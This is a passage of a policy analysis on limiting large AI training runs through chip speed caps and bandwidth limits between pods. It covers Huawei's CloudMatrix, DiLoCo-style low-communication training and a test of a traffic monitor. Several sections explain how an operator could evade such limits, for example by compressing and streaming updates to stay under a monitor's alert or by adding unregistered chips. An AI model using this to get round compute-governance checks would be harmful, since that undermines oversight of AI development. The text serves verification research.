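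Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, had to use less advanced manufacturing, so it used more chips. In 2025 it described its strategy as building very large pods with the manufacturing processes available to mainland China. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips with optical links. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which has 72 Blackwell chips. Each Huawei chip has about a third of a Blackwell's performance, but the CloudMatrix has more than five times as many chips. According to Tom's Hardware, it performs 300 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, compared with 180 × 10¹⁵ for Nvidia's system. Rahman uses lower figures, 230 × 10¹⁵ and 162 × 10¹⁵, which still put Huawei ahead.

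Huawei's system also uses 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's Blackwell system, or about 2.5 times as much per operation. Each Huawei chip, including its share of the cooling and network, draws about 77% as much power as a Blackwell and runs at 31% of the speed. The system fills 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches, and contains 6,912 optical transceivers. Nvidia announced a similar 256-chip design in 2022 but never produced it. Patel and colleagues say this was because it was too expensive, unreliable and power-hungry. They argue that the extra power matters little in China, where electricity is plentiful and chips are scarce.

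CloudMatrix is an imperfect test of a speed cap. Its Ascend 910C chips are slow because of how they are made, not because of a built-in cap, and a modern chip with a cap would probably use less power for the same work. But CloudMatrix shows that engineers can combine hundreds of weaker chips into a system that outperforms the leading product of its time, at a cost a determined buyer will pay.

Huawei's newer systems use faster chips and larger pods. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD shown in July 2026 has 1,024 chips (Zhang, Li and Zheng, 2026, *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC*). The Atlas 960E, which Huawei (2026) announced in September, has up to 4,096. Both are smaller than the pods that Huawei announced in 2025, which were to have 8,192 and 15,488 chips. The company expects the first of the new Ascend 960 chips to be ready in early 2027.

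| System | Chips | Total speed (10¹⁵ operations per second) | Speed per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 180 (16-bit) | 2.5 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 300 (16-bit) | 0.8 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 1,024 | 1,000 (8-bit) | 1.0 |
| Huawei Atlas 960E SuperPoD | 4,096 | 8,000 (8-bit) | 2.0 |

The 8-bit figures are not directly comparable with the 16-bit ones. A Blackwell chip performs about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, or 5 × 10¹⁵, so Huawei's 2027 chip will be about 40% as fast as a 2025 Nvidia chip.

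Huawei builds larger pods because slow links between small servers waste time. According to Caijing's report on its September keynote, *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), communication takes more than 40% of training time in a conventional cluster of 100,000 chips. In Huawei's simulations, utilisation is 2.75 times higher when the same number of chips works in pods of about 4,000. Eliminating a 40% wait would raise utilisation by only two thirds, so either the wait is much longer or the simulation includes other savings. If the 40% figure is roughly right, an operator who has to join many small groups of chips needs well over 1/f times as many chips.

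Nvidia's H20 has also lost some of its importance. *China's Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market* (Uko, 2026) reports that Huawei claims its Ascend 950PR has about 2.87 times the H20's performance in running finished models. If so, a per-chip cap on Nvidia's exports no longer holds Chinese buyers to the H20's reduced speed if they can get the Huawei chip instead.

### When a tax becomes a barrier

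If the operator can obtain enough chips to compensate for a per-chip cap, the cap makes the run more expensive, and the operator decides whether the model is worth the extra money. If not, the cap limits the size of the run to roughly the number of chips available × f × each chip's normal useful output × the time allowed, no matter how much the operator is willing to spend.

China's supply of Huawei chips could support a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but probably not one of 10²⁷. By September 2026 Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 pods of Ascend 910C chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). At 384 chips per pod, that is at least 384,000 chips. If they reach 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would need 37,000 to 48,000 of them, depending on whether SemiAnalysis's or Rahman's performance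 figure is right, which would be expensive but possible. A run of 10²⁷ operations in the same time would need 370,000 to 480,000, about as many as all those pods contain, and a single operator could hardly obtain them all from their owners.

AI chips were still in short supply in late 2026. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei postponed its overseas sales because demand in China exceeded what it could make. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". In such a market, an operator who tries to double its purchases also pushes up the price, so the extra cost of using more chips rises well before chips run out.

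A speed cap that would prevent a large training run on a short schedule may only make it more expensive if the operator has more time. Over the two years that Rahman considers plausible under an international agreement, the run of 10²⁷ operations would need only 50,000 to 65,000 Ascend 910Cs. A regulator who wants a speed cap to prevent such a run therefore also has to limit the number of chips an operator can gather, and has to assume that the operator is patient. A cumulative cap makes this easier, because the authority that issues the budgets also decides the total work all the chips may do.

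Rahman recommends a registry that tracks who owns each chip, and argues that it works especially well against operators who need extra hardware to make up for inefficiency. But newer training methods can combine different types of chip in one run, so an operator could supplement registered, capped chips with unregistered ones made before the cap took effect. Until those older chips wear out, an estimate of the largest possible run has to include them at full speed.

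## Training over slow links

Ordinary training, in which copies of the model exchange gradients after every step, does not work across the slow links that a communication limit leaves between pods. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives an extreme example. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, was trained in about 235,000 steps. If its copies had exchanged gradients over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second, each exchange would have taken about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

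Low-communication training avoids most of this traffic, and engineers have cut the time pods spend waiting for data to a few per cent of the run. How much learning is lost is harder to judge, because nobody has measured it for a large model trained in hundreds of pods.

### One round of DiLoCo

The idea is decades older than today's language models. Its simplest form is local SGD. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the basic procedure of adjusting a model's weights slightly after each batch of data. In local SGD, each copy of the model trains on its own data for H steps, then the copies average their weights and continue from the average.

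Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted this scheme to language models. One round has five steps:

1. Every pod starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each pod trains its copy for H steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others.
3. Each pod compares its new weights with the old ones and sends the difference.
4. The system averages the differences from all the pods.
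5. An "outer" update applies this average to the shared model, and every pod begins the next round from the result.

If θ is the shared model at the start of a round, and θₘ is the copy that pod m has at the end, the average difference across M pods is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

Local SGD would use θ − Δ, the average of the copies, as the new model. DiLoCo instead treats Δ as a gradient and adds momentum, which carries part of the change from earlier rounds into the current one. Changes that point the same way every round build up, while those that keep reversing cancel out. Plain averaging performed poorly in the 2023 experiments.

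Δ contains one number per parameter, as a gradient does, so each exchange is as large as before. But the pods exchange data once every H steps instead of every step, which cuts total traffic by a factor of H.

The copies drift apart because a gradient is only accurate for the weights at which the chip computed it. After one step on different data, two copies have slightly different weights, so they compute their next gradients from different starting points. The differences accumulate until the next exchange.

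Longer rounds reduce traffic but allow more drift. In a test on a model with 150 million parameters, Douillard and colleagues compared exchanges every 50 steps with exchanges every 1,000. The longer rounds used a twentieth of the traffic and raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.9%.

In the main DiLoCo experiment, eight pods synchronizing every 500 steps reached a perplexity of 15.02, better than the 15.30 from an ordinary run that used the same amount of data and computation. To finish in the same time, the ordinary run used batches eight times the normal size, and a model learns less per operation from large batches. When the researchers kept the normal batch size and let the ordinary run take eight times as long, it reached 14.72, better than DiLoCo. The largest model in these experiments had only 400 million parameters.

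### What the later versions removed

The original method still requires a fast link for a short time, because the pods all send their changes at once, and the pods then have to wait for the result. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) made three changes to fix this in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*. They divided the model into fragments and exchanged one fragment at a time, which spreads the same traffic more evenly over time. They let the pods continue training while a fragment was in transit. They also rounded each number to 4 bits before sending it.

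In tests on a model of 1 billion parameters, mostly with two copies, Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 400 times less data than ordinary training and reached almost the same loss with each of three amounts of training data. For the smallest amount, the calculated training time over a link of 1 gigabit per second was 109 hours with ordinary training and 53 minutes with Streaming DiLoCo, compared with 40 minutes if communication took no time. Updates that arrive late are slightly out of date, but in a separate test a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%.

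Slow links can delay training less when the model is larger. When engineers double the width of a layer, the data to exchange grows about fourfold, while the arithmetic can grow about eightfold if the batches grow as well. The arithmetic in each step then takes longer relative to the exchange, so more of the exchange can finish while the chips are still computing. This advantage shrinks if the operator also adds chips to speed up each step.

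Sparse compression shrinks the messages further by sending only the largest changes. Douillard and colleagues found that leaving values out damaged the model much more than rounding them did. Error feedback remedies this. Each pod keeps a record of what it did not send and adds it to its changes in the next round, so a small change that recurs in every round eventually becomes large enough to send.

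Covenant-72B, the 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, was trained with a method of this kind called SparseLoCo. Each pod sent fewer than 2% of its changes, rounded to 2 bits each, which made the messages 146 times smaller. Error feedback is probably much of the reason this worked. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports a Google test without error feedback, in which rounding to 4 bits raised the loss by 0.09% but rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32%. The two systems also differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison.

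Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, lets pods train at different speeds. A central program running on ordinary processors holds the shared model. It collects fragments from whichever pods are ready, waits briefly for the rest, and gives more weight to pods that have processed more data. If a pod fails, the others continue. When it recovers, it copies the current state from a working pod and rejoins.

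The same flexibility lets a single training run combine different chips. Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two kinds of TPU, with the slowest pods 18% behind the fastest, and added further random variation in speed. When every pod had to wait for the slowest, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. The decoupled method raised that to 100%, and the model scored about the same on standard tests. Without the grace period, the average score on image tests fell from about 37 to 26.

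Pods can also join a run temporarily. In another test, extra pods joined and left on a simulated day-and-night cycle. With the most extra capacity, the run finished in 62% of the original time with the same total computation and little loss of quality. An operator could therefore use a commercial fleet whenever customers leave it idle. An inspector looking for a fixed group of identical chips working continuously could miss such a run.

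### What the copies lose by training apart

Charles and colleagues measured how the learning penalty varies with model size and the number of copies. In their main comparison, the copies trained alone for 30 steps at a time. The table shows how much higher or lower the final loss was than in an ordinary run with the same model size and data.

| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
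| 90 million | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty grows with the number of copies. It shrinks as the model gets larger, at least up to 2.4 billion parameters, but may stop shrinking beyond that. With four copies, the penalty was 0.26% at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. The researchers tuned the smaller models extensively but used predicted settings for the two largest, so better tuning might reduce the penalty. Even so, these results provide little evidence that it disappears in very large models.

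An operator could make up a gap of 0.29% with about 6% more computation, if lowering the loss by 1% takes about 23% more, as on the curve for ordinary training. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the fairer comparison is with a single copy that also gets DiLoCo's outer update. Compared with that single copy, four copies at 10 billion parameters had a loss 0.48% higher, which would take about 10% more computation to make up. For eight copies at 2.4 billion parameters, the gap was 1.5%, which would take about 36% more.

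There is much less evidence for larger numbers of pods. In the 2023 experiments, Douillard and colleagues used up to 64 pods, each trained for the same number of steps, so adding pods also added computation. Perplexity fell from 16.23 with one pod to 15.08 with eight, but only to 14.95 with 64, an improvement of less than 1% for eight times the computation. The model had only 150 million parameters, and ordinary training with such a large combined batch would probably have gained little too. A larger model might make better use of 64 pods, but nobody has published a test of this.

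Google's engineers found one reason why additional copies contribute less. The changes from different pods were almost at right angles, so they had little in common. The average of M such changes is shorter than each one by a factor of about √M, so with 16 pods the shared model moves only a quarter as far as each pod did. The engineers corrected for this by averaging the lengths and directions separately, which helped considerably with 16 pods. But the model still averaged only 33.6 on image tests, compared with 37.6 for eight pods.

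With eight pods, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* found no consistent drop in performance in models of up to 9 billion parameters. The 9-billion-parameter model averaged 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for the same size of model trained the ordinary way. Test scores are noisier than training loss, so a penalty of the size that Charles and colleagues measured might not show up in them. More data may also help. A 2-billion-parameter model trained across eight pods did slightly worse than an ordinarily trained one when both used 26 billion tokens, and slightly better when both used 1.3 trillion.

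### Runs over real networks

Most of these experiments took place inside data centres, where researchers can imitate infrequent communication without slow links. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a long-distance test in which Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The links ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, below the limit of 1 gigabyte (8 gigabits) per second suggested for a fixed set. The eight pods completed each step about as fast as they would have in a single data centre, because each exchange finished while the chips were still computing.

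Google also reported that this was more than 20 times faster than ordinary training over the same links. The engineers call that comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning ordinary training across regions would reserve more bandwidth. Another headline comparison also uses a weak baseline. Douillard reports that under simulated hardware failures, chips did useful work 88% of the time with the new method and 27% with ordinary training that stops whenever a chip fails. Ordinary training that continues with the remaining chips reached 58%. The results from the 12-billion-parameter test concern its speed, so they don't add to the evidence on learning.

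Covenant-72B is the more demanding test of model quality. An average of about 17 pods contributed to each round, with a maximum of 20. At least 70 participants joined and left as they liked over the whole run. The pods exchanged changes every 30 steps, more than three times as often as in the earlier INTELLECT-1 run. Although the model was seven times larger, each exchange took 70 seconds, compared with more than eight minutes for INTELLECT-1, mainly because of the compression.

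The closest comparison is K2, a 65-billion-parameter model that the research group LLM360 trained in an ordinary cluster. K2 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Covenant-72B on 1.1 trillion, which took similar amounts of computation, about 5.5 × 10²³ and 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Covenant-72B scored higher on three of seven tests and lower on four. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it got 67.1% and K2 got 65.5%. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, it got 80.6% and K2 got 82.9%. These scores rule out a disastrous penalty but not a moderate one, because the two models learned from different data. Better data for Covenant-72B could hide a learning loss of 20% or 30%.

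The developers also had to extend the training schedule because participation fell below expectations. Near the end, the loss stopped improving until they made the outer updates smaller. Another internet-trained model did much worse. In *Covenant-72B*'s evaluations, an early version of the 40-billion-parameter Consilience model, trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what random guessing would achieve. Consilience used a different training method and different data, so slow links may not be the cause. But its score shows that a large internet run can use a great deal of computation and still produce a poor model.

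*Covenant-72B* reports connection speeds that are difficult to reconcile with its other figures. It gives limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. With 146-fold compression, each pod's message is about 2 gigabytes, and every pod has to download messages from up to 19 others. At 500 megabits per second this would take about ten minutes, not 70 seconds. The figures would roughly agree if the limit applied separately to each of the eight chips in a pod, giving the pod about 4 gigabits per second. In that case the pods' links were more like those in Google's test than a home connection.

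In this way of exchanging messages, each pod downloads every other pod's message, so the traffic it receives grows in proportion to the number of pods. With 1,000 pods, each would download about 2 terabytes per round. A central server could combine the messages first, but the combined message would be less sparse and therefore larger than any single one.

### A few large sites or many small pods

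"Distributed training" can mean a large company connecting several of its own data centres, or an operator combining hundreds or thousands of small pods over ordinary internet connections. Success with a few large sites is weak evidence that many small pods would work.

The 10-gigawatt system of 23 data centres in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* belongs to the easier kind. It would train a model using 5 × 10²⁸ operations in about 100 days. The sites would synchronise after every step, about once every five seconds, instead of using low-communication training. They would be connected by dedicated optical fibre carrying 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second. Light would take 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 kilometres of fibre, and each exchange would take less than a quarter of a second. In the worst case, communication would add five days to the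 run.

Because the copies stay in sync, this design does not make learning any worse. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres, excluding chips. Companies have already split training between sites on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Distance alone therefore does little to prevent training. A fixed-set rule would block Epoch AI's design because the rule forbids the fast links, wherever the pods are.

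Measurements on models with up to 10 billion parameters suggest that a company with only two or four very large pods could switch to low-communication training with a penalty of about 10% or less. A communication limit that allows such large pods would therefore hardly slow the company down.

Small pods with home-grade connections are a much harder case. Covenant-72B is the best-known example of internet training, but each of its pods had at least eight Nvidia B200s, which were among the most powerful chips available. The largest run that Rahman models has more than 2,300 copies of the model, over 100 times as many as Covenant-72B, connected at 100 megabits per second. No experiment has come close to this combination.

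At the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest centralised runs. Epoch AI found that the computation used in internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the trend will last that long, mainly because volunteers and small companies cannot gather enough chips. At its peak, the volunteer project Folding@home had enough computing power for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. The difficulty of gathering chips does not apply to an operator who already owns them and splits them up to avoid a limit.

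A fixed-set rule would produce a setup between the two cases. The pods might all be in one building, with reliable power and short connections, but there would be many of them. If a pod has 256 chips, the 29,000 chips in the example run of 10²⁶ operations would form about 113 pods. If each pod held its own copy of the model, the operator would have more than five times as many copies as Covenant-72B's maximum.

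The penalty for 113 copies has to be extrapolated, and estimates differ by method. From the results of Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the computation, so a run needs 1.5 times as much to compensate. If every further eightfold increase multiplies the computation needed by 1.5 again, the total multiple is about 2.5 for 113 copies and about 6 for 10,000. Using only the 25% penalty measured at 2.4 billion parameters would lower the figure for 113 copies to about 1.7. Rahman's estimate is higher, with a multiple of 3.9 from lost learning in the run modelled with 101 pods.

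Buying more chips to make up for the loss adds more pods, which increases the loss. With Epoch AI's multiple of 2.5, the operator could keep the 29,000 chips and train for 250 days instead of 100. To finish in 100 days, the operator would need about 91,000 chips in 356 pods, a multiple of 3.1.

Making the pods smaller would not raise this multiple much. By Epoch AI's rule, halving the pod size while keeping the same number of chips doubles the number of copies but raises the multiple by only about 14%. Using pods of 32 chips instead of 256 would raise it by half, from 2.5 to about 3.8. Smaller pods would be a bigger problem if they no longer had enough memory for the whole model, or if the links between them were too slow to finish each exchange before the next was due.

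## How low a bandwidth limit would have to be

Proposed limits on the links between pods differ by a factor of 8,000. The loosest, from the US Commerce Department's request for comment, is 1 gigabyte per second. Google has already trained a model across four regions at full speed over slower links. Scher and Thiergart suggest the strictest limit, 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s), which is 125 kilobytes per second (KB/s). A limit of 1 megabyte per second (MB/s) is therefore eight times looser than theirs.

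A useful bandwidth limit has to make large training runs impractical while leaving pods enough bandwidth to serve customers. Whether any limit can do both depends on how far developers can reduce the traffic that training needs.

### Tokens are small and gradients are large

Inference (running a finished model to answer requests) needs almost no communication between pods, because each pod holds its own copy of the model, receives text and sends text back. In training, the pods have to exchange gradients as large as the model itself.

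Scher and Thiergart compare the bandwidth needed for training and inference, using Llama 3.1-405B as an example. During most of its training, each copy of the model occupied 128 H100s. Its gradients filled about 810 gigabytes and each step took 6.2 seconds, so exchanging them after every step required about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. For inference, Meta reported that 16 H100s could process about 5,000 input tokens per second, which scales to 40,000 for 128 chips. A token takes at most 17 bits to send, so the 128 chips need about 85 kilobytes per second for input. They need less for output, because models generate tokens more slowly than they process them. Ordinary training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

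Low-communication training narrows this gap. Scher and Thiergart assume that an operator could exchange 100 times less data, 100 times less often, which reduces the required bandwidth to 13 MB/s. They want a limit that would slow even this kind of training about 100-fold. A limit of 1 Mbit/s (125 KB/s) would do so and is still just above the 85 KB/s required for inference. They describe the number as an illustration and say that setting a real limit would require detailed advice from AI developers.

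An operator could also split one model between pods, which would then exchange activations (intermediate results) instead of gradients. Activations are much smaller than a full set of gradients but far larger than the tokens. In Scher and Thiergart's example, each token's activations consist of 5,000 numbers, so a 1 Mbit/s link carries the activations for only 12.5 tokens per second. Even with 100-fold compression, training would run about 2,000 times slower than Meta's did.

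Scher and Thiergart would enforce the limit in network equipment, whereas a fixed set would apply the same kind of limit inside the chips. A physical switch would set each pod's outside link to slow or fast, and cameras and occasional inspections would confirm its position. Inspectors could do this without seeing the operator's code, data or model. They would also have to rule out hidden links, because a radio connection as fast as a 5G phone's might be enough for a pod to join a training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

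### How long one exchange takes

A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Sending that much data at 1 MB/s takes about nine days, so a 100-day run would have time for only about 11 exchanges. If the operator compresses the updates 150-fold, roughly as in *Covenant-72B*, each exchange takes about 90 minutes and the run has time for 1,600. At 1 Mbit/s, a compressed exchange takes 12 hours, so the run has time for about 200.

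Because pods can keep training during an exchange, a slow link delays the run only if the exchange takes longer than the pods can usefully train alone. The lowest bandwidth that causes no delay is

bandwidth = model size / (compression × steps between exchanges × time per step)

The table applies this formula to Llama 3.1-405B. At 40% utilisation, an ordinary run on Meta's 16,384 chips would take about 67 days.

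| Compression | Steps between exchanges | Bandwidth for no delay | Length of run at 1 MB/s | Length of run at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 131 GB/s | 24,000 years | 190,000 years |
| 146-fold | 30 | 30 MB/s | 5.5 years | 44 years |
| 100-fold | 100 | 13 MB/s | 2.4 years | 19 years |
| 150-fold | 500 | 1.7 MB/s | 117 days | 2.6 years |
| 150-fold | 1,000 | 0.9 MB/s | 67 days | 15 months |

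The row with 30 steps matches *Covenant-72B*, which showed that this combination works on a large model. With those methods, a limit of 1 MB/s would slow the run 30-fold. The row with 100 steps is Scher and Thiergart's assumption. The last two rows combine the compression of *Covenant-72B* with intervals that Douillard and colleagues tested on small models, and nobody has published a test of that combination on a large one.

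If the last row is achievable, a limit of 1 MB/s would cause no delay, but the operator would still lose some learning. In the small-model test, going from 50 steps to 1,000 raised the loss by about 1%, which would take roughly a quarter more computation to make up. Heavy compression might make this worse, and combining many copies would add a further penalty. The table also assumes that a server outside the pods can combine all the updates and return an equally compressed result.

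Restoring a 100-fold delay in that case would require a limit of about 9 KB/s, a tenth of what Scher and Thiergart allow for inference. They thought better methods were unlikely to close the gap between gradients and tokens, and even in the last row training needs ten times as much bandwidth as inference. But with only a tenfold gap, any limit that slows training 100-fold would also slow inference.

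Looser thresholds do little against these methods. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Rahman work, set 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) as the speed above which linked chips count as one cluster. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the drafters chose a speed that almost no home or ordinary office connection reaches, so that individuals would not break the rule by accident. At that speed, the compressed exchange in the 400-billion-parameter example takes less than two seconds. The draft separately covered any chips networked to work together, but an operator caught with one small pod could deny that it was part of a larger run. MIRI has since added a memory threshold.

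### A test on four chips

The most direct test of a bandwidth limit is in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), a project that Scher supervised. Sarbakysh and Moskvin rented two machines, each with two A100s (Nvidia's predecessor to the H100), joined them with a 100 Gbit/s link, and measured the traffic between the machines during several kinds of work.

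| Work | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two small language models | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| DiLoCo, with an exchange every 500 steps | Almost none, with bursts of 150–200 MB/s |
| Generating images | Up to 700 KB/s |
| Answering text requests | About 10 KB/s |

DiLoCo reduced total traffic about 100-fold, from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. An alert for sustained traffic above 1 MB/s still easily detected the training, because each exchange arrived as a burst far above any inference traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also propose 1 MB/s as a hard limit, which would stop the training runs they tested from finishing in a reasonable time.

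The test shows that a simple monitor can distinguish ordinary training from inference and catch a basic form of low-communication training. It is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch a careful evader, because Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe no compression of the DiLoCo updates and did not test the streaming version, which spreads each exchange over time. If the DiLoCo run lasted as long as the ordinary one, its traffic averaged about 20 MB/s. Compression like that in *Covenant-72B* would have reduced the average to about 0.14 MB/s, and if streaming had also smoothed out the bursts, the traffic might not have triggered the alert. A model of 400 billion parameters would be harder to hide, because its updates are 50 times larger.

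The 100-fold reduction is also partly due to the ordinary run it was measured against. In that run, the two machines divided the model between them, so they had to exchange weights as well as gradients at every step.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin list many limitations of their study. The models were small, and real services spread the work over far more chips and divide it in more complicated ways. The monitor was software running on the operator's own machines, so they call it "trivially spoofable". It took a reading only every 15 seconds and did not cover every network connection. They did not test scientific workloads such as weather simulation, or training methods that update only a small fraction of the weights.

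They also leave open whether a limit would slow reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks. Joshua Clymer, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, doubts that it would, because much of that work is inference. But the part that updates the model can still need fast links. Templar Research, in *Introducing PULSELoCo*, reports that its own low-communication method for reinforcement learning needs about 2.6 Gbit/s.

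### What slower links do to the price

Rahman estimates how much hardware an evader would need at different connection speeds. Every run in the table below performs the equivalent of 10²⁵ ordinary operations over about two years, using pods that each have no more computing power than 16 H100s. The last column gives effective compute, after the penalty for models that are too small.

| Bandwidth | Hardware cost | Pods | Effective compute (operations) |
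|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | $13 million | 16 | 5.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 300 Mbit/s | $19 million | 23 | 4.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 Mbit/s | $31 million | 34 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 30 Mbit/s | $119 million | 168 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 Mbit/s | $2.8 billion | 3,082 | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |

Reducing the bandwidth from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s raises the cost less than threefold. Reducing it further to 30 Mbit/s nearly quadruples the cost, and going from there to 10 Mbit/s multiplies it by 24. If a physical barrier caused that last increase, a regulator could set a limit of 10 Mbit/s and expect it to stop almost everyone.

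Part of the 24-fold rise in cost, from $119 million to $2.8 billion, pays for a better model. The $2.8 billion run trains 310 billion parameters on a nearly ideal amount of data, while the $119 million run trains 250 billion parameters on seven times the ideal amount. For the same effective compute, the cost rises about 15-fold.

Most of the rest comes from a change of method. At 30 Mbit/s and above, every pod holds a complete copy of the model. At 10 Mbit/s, Rahman's simulator splits each copy between two pods, which must pass activations over the slow link throughout the run. Rahman's figures imply that each of the roughly 49,000 chips the operator buys for this run does only about 1% as much useful work as a chip in the other rows, because it spends nearly all its time waiting.

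The reason complete copies should stop working at 10 Mbit/s is not obvious. If the link is a third as fast, the pods can train alone for three times as long, which lowers efficiency by only about 0.02 under Rahman's formula. But the simulator chooses the cheapest arrangement it finds, so complete copies must have been either more expensive than the one it chose or unable to reach the target.

Two other runs in Rahman's results suggest a reason. Both use 34 pods, but one exchanges updates every 19 steps and the other every 20. Efficiency falls from 0.370 to 0.364, more than ten times the drop that the formula predicts. The simulator therefore seems to penalise long intervals more than the formula does, and experiments have not established which is more accurate for large models.

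Rahman also writes that DiLoCo stays workable on slower connections if the operator compresses updates further and exchanges them less often. The simulator's default compression is fixed at 150-fold, and its three modes don't cover every arrangement. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026), for example, describes a run in which well-connected pods hold complete copies of the model while groups of weaker machines share a copy.

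If the trend in cost between 100 and 30 Mbit/s continued, the run at 10 Mbit/s would cost about $400 million. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that much of the jump to $2.8 billion comes from the options in the simulator. The estimates are good evidence that costs rise steeply below 100 Mbit/s, but not that training becomes impossible at any particular speed. They also cover only speeds well above Scher and Thiergart's 1 Mbit/s.

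### How DeepSeek worked around a mild limit

Engineers have already had to work with slower links on the H800, which connects to other chips in the same server at only 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek (2024) used 2,048 of these chips to train DeepSeek-V3, which was among the best models of its time. The full training took 2.79 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek valued at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments.

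DeepSeek's engineers designed the model and the training software around the chip's weaknesses. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that the engineers avoided tensor parallelism in training because it depends most on the links that Nvidia had slowed. The engineers also gave each server eight 400 Gbit/s network cards, since the US rules had not led Nvidia to slow the connections between servers.

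DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts, and uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. The experts sit on different servers, so this routing creates a lot of traffic between them. The engineers limited how many servers each token could visit and scheduled the transfers to happen while the chips were calculating. DeepSeek reports that this hid nearly all of the communication delay.

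The training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so each H800 performed about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. That is 86% of the rate assumed for the H100s in the 29,000-chip example. The comparison makes the H800 look better than it should, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, which can double the chip's speed. Nobody trained the same model on H100s, so we don't know exactly how much the slower links slowed training, but the effect was clearly small enough for DeepSeek to build a leading model.

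This result is evidence that a limit on one kind of link encourages operators to move traffic to another, so the rule should cover all traffic that leaves the chip or pod. It does not mean that engineers could work around a much stricter limit, because the H800's links are still about 3 million times faster than 1 Mbit/s.

### How large a pod can be

A bandwidth limit does not restrict training that stays inside a pod. A pod of 128 H100s, the size that Scher and Thiergart suggest, could perform about 4.4 × 10²³ operations in 100 days, nearly as many as the *Covenant-72B* run used. In two years it could perform 3.3 × 10²⁴, as many as DeepSeek-V3 took. A bandwidth limit alone therefore could not enforce a treaty ban on runs above 10²⁴ operations.

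Pods of this size also make it easier to train in many pods at once. During training, 128 H100s can hold a complete copy of a model with about 700 billion parameters, while a pod of 16 can hold only about 91 billion. An operator using 16-chip pods would have to train a smaller model or split each copy between pods, which left Rahman's chips idle.

Smaller pods would therefore strengthen the limit but make inference less efficient. Scher and Thiergart note that about ten chips can hold some of the best models of 2024, and that larger groups serve users more efficiently. Even 128 chips may be too few. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how DeepSeek serves its models on H800s, using groups of 32 chips to process users' requests and groups of 144 to generate the answers.

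The chips that read a request and the chips that write the answer would have to be in the same pod, because the first group passes stored results to the second. Zhao and colleagues put the size of these results at 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 516 kilobytes for Llama 3.1-405B. A 1 MB/s link could therefore carry the results for only about 14 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3, or two for Llama. DeepSeek would have to redesign its service unless its pods could have at least 176 chips.

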